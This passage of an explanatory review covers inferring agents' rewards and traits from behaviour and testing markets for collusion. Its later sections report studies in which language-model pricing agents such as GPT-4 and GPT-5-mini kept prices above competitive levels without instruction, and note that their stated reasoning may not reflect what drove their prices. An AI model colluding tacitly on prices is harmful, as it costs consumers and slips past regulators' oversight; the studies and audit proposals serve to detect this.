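Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can be almost as large as the number of steps in the game, even when the learned policies match the recorded behaviour exactly. In their example, the experts follow a path with zero reward. If the first player leaves it, the players reach a state that does not appear in the recordings. The experts' policy for that state would stop either player from reaching a better path alone, but the learned policy lets the first player move to a path with a reward of 1 per step. In a game of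 H steps, the player gains H − 2 by deviating, or 98 if H = 100. Recording the experts for longer would not help, because they never visit that state.

Tang and colleagues offer two remedies. If the experts visit every state at least occasionally, the MALICE algorithm can give more weight to recordings of the states that a deviating player would reach. Without this reweighting, the bound on the regret gap is inversely proportional to how often the experts visit their rarest state, so a frequency of 0.1% multiplies the bound by a thousand. If some states are missing from the recordings, the BLADES algorithm asks the experts what they would do there. Tang and colleagues give guarantees for both algorithms but no experiments.

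*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that if the experts are in a Nash equilibrium and visit every state, a policy that exactly matches how often they take each joint action in each state is also a Nash equilibrium. Matching only how often they visit each state is not enough. In one example, the learned policy visits all three states as often as the experts do but earns an average of −1 per step instead of 2/3. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player could gain at least 16.7 in total by deviating from it.

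Exact matching is unrealistic with limited data, so they also study small errors. In general, even a tiny copying error can leave a player with a great deal to gain by deviating. The exception is when every expert has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. The most that a player can then gain is

2nε / (1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of players and ε measures how far the copied action probabilities are from the experts'. For two players with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this is 0.4, compared with a largest possible gain of 20. When γ is 0.99, the bound rises to 40 out of a possible 200.

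However, experts with dominant strategies, such as players who always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, reveal especially little about their incentives.

### Settling for a compatible reward

Some researchers no longer claim to find the true reward. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, cite Freihaut and Ramponi's results on ambiguity and aim instead for a compatible reward, one that makes the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives. Their method, MA-UITD, needs only recordings, whereas MAMQL's tests also used new play in a simulator. It assumes that an agent's reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in:

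r_i(s′) = Φ(s′) · w_i.

All agents share the features Φ, and the weights w_i describe what agent i cares about. For each action an agent could take, MA-UITD predicts the discounted total of each feature that would follow, averaged over the other agents' actions. It adjusts these predictions and the weights until the recorded actions score well and the predictions are consistent from one step to the next.

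The researchers compared MA-UITD with MAMQL and MA-AIRL in several games. One was a shorter version of Gems, in which a private gem gives a reward of 1 and a purple gem gives each agent 6. This game is essentially a stag hunt. Half the demonstrations came from agents that cooperated and half from agents that competed. Another game was Simple Push, in which a "good" agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary gets in its way. The table shows the correlations between inferred and true rewards in held-out recordings.

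| Method | Gems: purple share of gems collected | Gems: reward correlation | Simple Push, good agent: score | Simple Push, good agent: reward correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50% | – | −7.23 | – |
| MA-AIRL | 0% | 0.23 | −7.89 | 0.58 |
| MAMQL | 51% | 0.14 | −7.44 | 0.00 |
| MA-UITD | 45% | 0.71 | −7.32 | 0.85 |

In Gems, MAMQL matched the experts' mixture of cooperation and competition almost perfectly, although its share of purple gems varied considerably between training runs. But the reward it inferred was barely related to the true one. In Simple Push, MAMQL played better than MA-AIRL but inferred a worse reward. Ranking methods by their behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how well they infer rewards.

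A low correlation does not prove that a reward is useless, because the difference may only be potential-based shaping. MA-UITD also had an advantage because it assumes that reward depends only on the state an agent enters. Shaping rewards generally depend on the state it leaves as well, so this assumption rules most of them out. The assumption was correct for these simulated games, but it may not be for people or animals.

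Zhang and colleagues also applied MA-UITD to recordings of five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse had become a leader and the other a follower. The inferred rewards suggested that leaders cared mainly about their own location, and that followers cared more about being close to their partner (p = 0.026 at short distances).

There was no true reward to compare the inferred rewards with. A follower may stay close to its partner because that is how it gets a reward available only when both mice are in the same zone, and not because it values closeness for its own sake. The researchers represented each mouse's reward as a sum of separate parts for its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The two position parts cannot add up to a reward that depends on both mice being in the same zone, so the distance part may represent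 that reward instead.

### Inferring traits instead of rewards

Language-model agents can also try to summarise a partner's behaviour without inferring a reward function. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rate their partners from 1 to 7 on eight traits. Four, including trustworthiness, describe a partner's intentions, and four, including reliability, describe its competence. The agents gave evidence for each rating and used the ratings when choosing their next action.

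The researchers tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in 50-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Its partners were simple programs with one fixed probability of choosing to cooperate and another of carrying out the action they chose. The table compares agents that rated traits with agents that only reasoned step by step about past rounds. The first three rows give F1 scores, which measure accuracy, with 1 being perfect.

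| Measure | Prisoner's dilemma, without ratings | Prisoner's dilemma, with ratings | Stag hunt, without ratings | Stag hunt, with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising cooperative partners | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| The same, with inconsistent partners | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Choosing the best action | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Deviation from the best possible payoff | 135% | 78% | 65% | 15% |

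Rating traits helped the agents deal with these partners, but the test does not show that the agents can infer incentives. The partners had no incentives, because they acted at random with fixed probabilities regardless of what the agent did. A partner counted as "cooperative" if it cooperated more than half the time. A selfish player who cooperates only to avoid retaliation could earn the same rating, even though they would defect in the last round.

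Abdurahman and colleagues' experiments with Werewolf come closer to testing whether agents infer incentives. In this game, a secret team of werewolves tries to eliminate the other players, the villagers. On a seven-point scale, agents rated villagers 0.75 points higher than werewolves on trustworthiness and 0.73 points lower on maliciousness. The ratings therefore contained some information about the werewolves' opposed goals, which they were trying to hide, but the differences were modest.

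### What a claim of reward recovery should survive

A correct reward should predict how an agent behaves with partners who are not in the recordings, but only some partners make this a useful test. In the game of chicken, the first driver should go straight only if the other driver goes straight less than 10% of the time. With any other partner, the true and misleading rewards both predict that the first driver will swerve, so the test would not reveal the mistake. The inferred reward should also predict better than a copy of the old behaviour, which the neural-network reward in the auction failed to do.

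Changing the rules of the environment can show that an inferred reward only encodes the old policy. Suppose a driver earns 2 for arriving, γ is 0.9, and the left road takes two steps while the right road takes four. The left road is worth 1.62 and the right road 1.31, so the driver goes left. A reward of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right explains this choice equally well. If roadworks then lengthen the left road to six steps, its value falls to 1.06 and the driver should switch to the right, but the reward for turning left would still predict a left turn.

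The published tests of MAMQL and MA-UITD evaluate the inferred rewards in the same games that produced the demonstrations, and they do not introduce unfamiliar partners.

Passing these tests is weak evidence for an inferred reward if a very different reward would also pass. Before running a test, researchers should therefore look for other rewards that fit the recordings about equally well, for example by changing the regularisation penalty or by searching separately for selfish, altruistic and hostile rewards. They can then choose a situation in which these rewards predict different behaviour. For the mice, an experimenter could start rewarding the follower for reaching a zone on its own. A follower that values closeness should still tend to stay near its partner, while one that only wants the experimenter's reward should learn to go to the zone alone.

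Sometimes changing a player's partners cannot show which of two candidate rewards is correct. In a one-shot game, for example, the two may differ only in the nonstrategic component, the part of a player's reward that depends only on the other players' actions. Unless an experimenter can give players some control over what the others do, we can conclude only that both rewards fit the behaviour.

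## How is collusion told from competition in a market?

Competition authorities can usually see what firms charge but not what their products cost to make. A high price can therefore come from competing firms with high costs or from colluding firms with low ones.

### One price, two explanations

Suppose two identical firms each decide how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. The price is 8, so the firms sell 4 units between them. If they compete, each maximises its own profit given the other's output. If they collude, they maximise their joint profit, as if each valued the other's profit as much as its own. We can cover both cases with the altruism weight λ, which is 0 for competition and 1 for collusion, although colluding firms may hold back output only because they fear retaliation. If each extra unit lowers the price by b, then in equilibrium

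price = marginal cost + b(1 + λ) × total output / 2,

where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Here b is 1 and output is 4, so marginal cost must be 6 − 2λ. Competing firms with a cost of 6 fit the observation, and so do colluding firms with a cost of 4 and every case in between.

Now suppose demand grows, so that the price is 15 minus total output. If marginal cost is constant, the price rises to 9 under competition and 9.5 under collusion, so the observer can tell from the new price which explanation is right.

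This comparison can fail if costs vary with output. Suppose the firms compete and each firm's marginal cost is 4 plus its output, so it is 6 when the firm sells 2 units. When demand grows, each firm sells 2.75 units, its marginal cost rises to 6.75, and the price reaches 9.5, exactly as under collusion. The two explanations would match for a demand shift of this kind of any size.

The economist Timothy Bresnahan showed in 1982 that a change in the slope of demand can distinguish collusion from competition. The table gives the price under each.

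| Price that buyers will pay | Competition, marginal cost 6 | Competition, rising marginal cost | Collusion, marginal cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − output | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 − output | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 − 2 × output | 10.7 | 10.9 | 12 |

In the last row, colluding firms again sell 4 units, but at a price of 12. An observer who assumed competition would calculate a marginal cost of 6 in the first row and 8 in the last, even though output is the same. A cost that depends only on output cannot take both values, so the observer can reject competition. Under collusion, the calculated cost is 4 in both rows. This test requires that the observer know the demand curve and that whatever changed its slope did not also change costs.

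### Which hypothesis needs implausible costs?

Modern tests apply similar reasoning to markets with many products. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (Hong, Kim and Kim, 2026) explains how these tests build on a 2014 paper by Steven Berry and Philip Haile. The researcher first estimates demand to find how many customers a firm would lose by raising a price. Each hypothesis about the firms' conduct then implies a markup for every product, and subtracting that markup from the product's price gives its implied marginal cost.

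The researcher then checks what the implied costs depend on. The cost of making a car depends on its size and engine, but should not depend on the design of a rival's car. A rival's design does affect the markup, because it changes how easily customers can be drawn away. If the hypothesis is wrong, the calculated markup responds incorrectly to that design, and the error makes the firm's implied costs appear to change whenever a rival redesigns its product.

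To compare two hypotheses, the researcher removes the part of the implied costs that the product's own features explain, and measures how strongly the remainder is related to factors that should not affect it. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the resulting measures for the two hypotheses, the test statistic is

T = √n (Q₁ − Q₂) / σ,

where n is the number of observations and σ is the estimated standard deviation of √n (Q₁ − Q₂). A value above 1.65 favours the second hypothesis at the 5% level, and a value below −1.65 favours the first. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson refined this approach in 2021 by allowing more flexible cost functions and by combining the outside factors in a way that makes the test more powerful.

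Hong and colleagues describe one application, a 2017 study of premium ice cream, which found that the behaviour of Ben & Jerry's and Häagen-Dazs was consistent with full coordination on both prices and the choice of products. This is evidence about behaviour and doesn't show whether anyone had made an agreement. The test only ranks the hypotheses it is given, so the top-ranked one may still be wrong.

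### A test without demand or cost estimates

Hong and colleagues propose a simpler test, which relies on colluding firms pricing each other's products as if they were their own. Suppose a firm with a tenth of the market improves one of its products. In a standard model of demand, it can then charge slightly more for its other products, because some of the customers who stop buying those will buy the improved one. If a competitor improves an equally popular product, the firm lowers its prices by about a ninth of that increase. But if the two firms are colluding, the firm raises its prices by as much as if it had improved its own product.

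A researcher fits two regressions that predict each product's price from its features. The first also uses the summed features of the same firm's other products, and the second includes the suspected partners' products in that sum. If the second predicts prices significantly better, that is evidence of collusion.

Hong and colleagues compared this test with the markup-based one in simulated markets with six firms. The table shows the median statistic across 500 datasets. Positive values favour collusion.

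| Simulated market | Price-regression test | Markup-based test |
|---|---|---|
| All six firms suspected, but competing | −1.66 | −7.13 |
| All six firms colluding | 3.31 | 3.56 |
| Two of the six colluding | 0.89 | 0.16 |

Both tests usually missed a coalition of two. The markup-based test was much less likely to wrongly flag firms that were not colluding, even though the researchers had withheld one of the factors that determined costs. But when consumers' tastes varied more, it failed to detect collusion among all six firms (−0.46), while the price-regression test still detected it (3.62).

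They also applied their test to two markets in South Korea. Hyundai and Kia, which sell about 65% of the country's new cars, have belonged to the same group since 1998. With data on 776 products from 13 brands, the test favoured joint pricing by brands with the same parent company over independent pricing by each brand (3.7) and over three wider forms of collusion. This is a useful check because the brands' ownership already suggests the answer.

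The second market was instant noodles, where four firms make over 90% of sales. In 2012 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined them 135 billion won for price collusion, but the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2015. Applied to prices from 2010 to 2019, the test favoured competition over full collusion and over three smaller coalitions, with test statistics between 2.6 and 18.7. This result has little bearing on the original case, which concerned 2001 to 2010.

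The test assumes that firms set prices, each sell more than one product and have constant marginal costs. It therefore does not apply to the two firms in the first example, which choose quantities of a single product. If firms buy inputs from the same suppliers, one firm's designs may affect another's costs, and the test may wrongly indicate collusion.

The test can also err when a firm's products are unusually close to those of its suspected partners. The features of the partners' products may then affect the firm's prices so strongly that competition looks like collusion. The researcher can in principle spot this error, because the two regressions give coefficients with opposite signs. The test may also miss collusion between firms whose products are poor substitutes, but such firms gain little from colluding. In the standard model, the test may wrongly report collusion if a suspected firm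 dominates the market, or miss collusion if the colluding firms have over half of the sales but under half of the products.

### Testing competition on its own

Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, test whether prices fit competition without comparing competition with a particular form of collusion. They assume that competing firms are usually close to a Nash equilibrium but not exactly in one. A regulator sees the firms' prices and the shocks to demand, then looks for the demand parameters that bring the prices closest to equilibrium. This is an inverse variational inequality problem, which means inferring the parameters of an equilibrium condition from its solutions.

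Each observation leaves a residual, which measures how far the prices still are from equilibrium. The regulator assumes that competing firms' residuals follow a known type of distribution and fits its parameter. The test statistic is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions,

D\* = max over d of |F_observed(d) − F_fitted(d)|,

and the regulator rejects competition if D\* exceeds a threshold.

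In simulations with two firms and samples of 10 to 500 observations, the test accepted competition in all eight samples from competing firms. It rejected competition in all but the smallest of the eight samples from colluding firms. These conditions were favourable because the competing firms' errors came from the type of distribution the test assumed. The firms also had no production costs, so the results do not show that the test could tell colluding firms with a cost of 4 from competing firms with a cost of 6. Hespanhol and Aswani stress that rejecting competition does not prove collusion, because the firms might make a different kind of mistake from the one the regulator expects.

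### High prices without an instruction to collude

Firms increasingly leave pricing to algorithms, which makes intent harder to establish. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. The sellers could remember the previous round's prices and learned to keep prices high by responding to each other's price cuts. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that nobody had programmed them to do this, so someone inspecting their code would find no intent to collude.

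Algorithms that cannot retaliate may also keep prices high by mistake. Some treat the market as fixed, although their rivals are learning too. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms in every pairing, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, prices were close to the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB. But when two copies of UCB played each other, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits, not from its rival's price, so these high prices cannot have come from a strategy of punishing price cuts. Using the wrong model of demand can also keep prices above the competitive level, according to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive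 Prices* (2026).

Sellers that use language models can reach high prices much faster. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Sara Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit over 300 rounds. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although they did not communicate and their instructions did not mention coordination. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that they also tended to follow a rival's price increases and cuts. This fits a strategy of reward and punishment, but it is weak evidence for one, because competing firms with similar products also follow each other's prices. A firm can profitably charge more when its rival does.

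Sellers' patience is a better clue to collusion, because the threat of a future price war should matter only to sellers who care about the future. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents raised prices by 57% and pairs of patient DeepSeek-R1 agents raised them by 22%, while short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents lowered them by 29%.

But the results also depend on what the agents can see. When Bichler and colleagues gave two language-model agents the full history of both sellers' prices and had them set a price every round, the agents kept prices high. Agents that instead received summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price. In further experiments with differentiated products, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history made the largest single changes, though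 individual runs varied widely. Prices may therefore differ between two markets because the algorithms receive different information, even if their owners want the same thing.

The agents' written reasoning also changed. When they had full histories and could see the rival's prices, 96–99% of their explanations discussed the rival, compared with 3–6% when they had summaries and could not see the rival's prices. These explanations are uncertain evidence of intent because they may not describe what produced the price.

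### Auditing a seller's prices

Neither code nor explanations reliably reveal collusion, so *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed auditing prices instead. The audit tests whether a seller could have earned more, given what its rivals were charging. A colluding seller could have earned more in the short run by undercutting its partners.

The audit uses a stricter form of regret than the earlier comparison with the best single action. Calibrated regret, or swap regret, considers each price separately and asks how much more the seller would have earned by replacing it with another price whenever it was used. For a seller with unit cost c, it is

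R(c) = Σ_p max over q of (1/T) Σ_t π_t(p) [(q − c)x_t(q) − (p − c)x_t(p)],

where T is the number of rounds, π_t(p) is the probability that the seller charged p in round t, and x_t(p) is the amount it would have sold at that price. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, their behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. The weaker form of regret is not enough. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which two sellers both pass on that measure while earning more than any correlated equilibrium would give them.

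An auditor sees sales only at the price that the seller charged. If the seller had a 10% chance of charging that price, the auditor multiplies the sales by ten, and over many rounds this gives the right average demand for every price in use. The original audit required sellers to use every price occasionally. Hartline and colleagues drop this requirement by assuming that the seller would have sold as much at an unused price as at the next lower price it used. This assumption is pessimistic, so a seller cannot pass the audit by withholding information.

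The auditor also does not know the seller's cost, so it calculates the regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest regret. Hartline explains that a similar method can infer what bidders in online advertising auctions are willing to pay. The researcher finds every combination of value and regret that fits the bids, without assuming that bidders are in equilibrium.

The audit may require an enormous amount of data to give reliable results. Suppose there are ten price levels up to a maximum of 1, and the seller charges its rarest price 1% of the time. Hartline and colleagues' guarantee then requires about 170 billion rounds to pass sellers whose regret is below 0.01 and fail those whose regret is above 0.02, each with 95% confidence. This is an upper bound, and fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues consider the audit best suited to online markets with very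 frequent sales.

### What passing the audit shows

More data would not solve the problem of unknown costs. In the first example, colluding firms with a cost of 4 sell 2 units each at a price of 8, and each earns a profit of 8. Either firm could earn 9 by selling 3 units, so each has a regret of 1 per round. But if their cost were 6, selling 2 units would be the best response and their regret would be zero. An auditor who considers a cost of 6 plausible would have to pass them.

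Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of Q-learners without memory. The two sellers had costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and usually settled on prices of 0.6 and 0.65, compared with 0.5 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor thought 0.3 was possible. A regulator would need other evidence, such as accounts or the costs recorded in the pricing software, to narrow the range of possible costs.

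Passing the audit therefore shows that the seller's prices were close to best responses for at least one plausible cost, but it reveals little about what the seller intended. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the seller ends up using the competitive algorithm, it passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. One seller's pass also doesn't show that the whole market is competitive, because a rival may be steering that seller towards high prices, in which case the rival should fail its own audit.

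Failing the audit does not prove intent to collude, because a badly designed algorithm can also miss opportunities to earn more. This matters in countries such as the United States, where it is generally legal for sellers to keep prices high without communicating. Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring sellers to pass the audit whatever their intentions, arguing that algorithms that can pass are readily available.

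A regulator with access to the algorithm could also run it and simulate a price cut by a rival. A seller that isn't colluding might also lower its price in response, so the regulator would need to look for a cut deeper than short-run profit can justify, followed by a return to the old price. This test could expose a strategy of punishment, but it would not detect every cause of high prices. UCB does not use its rival's price, so it would show no deliberate retaliation, yet two copies of it still kept prices close to the maximum.
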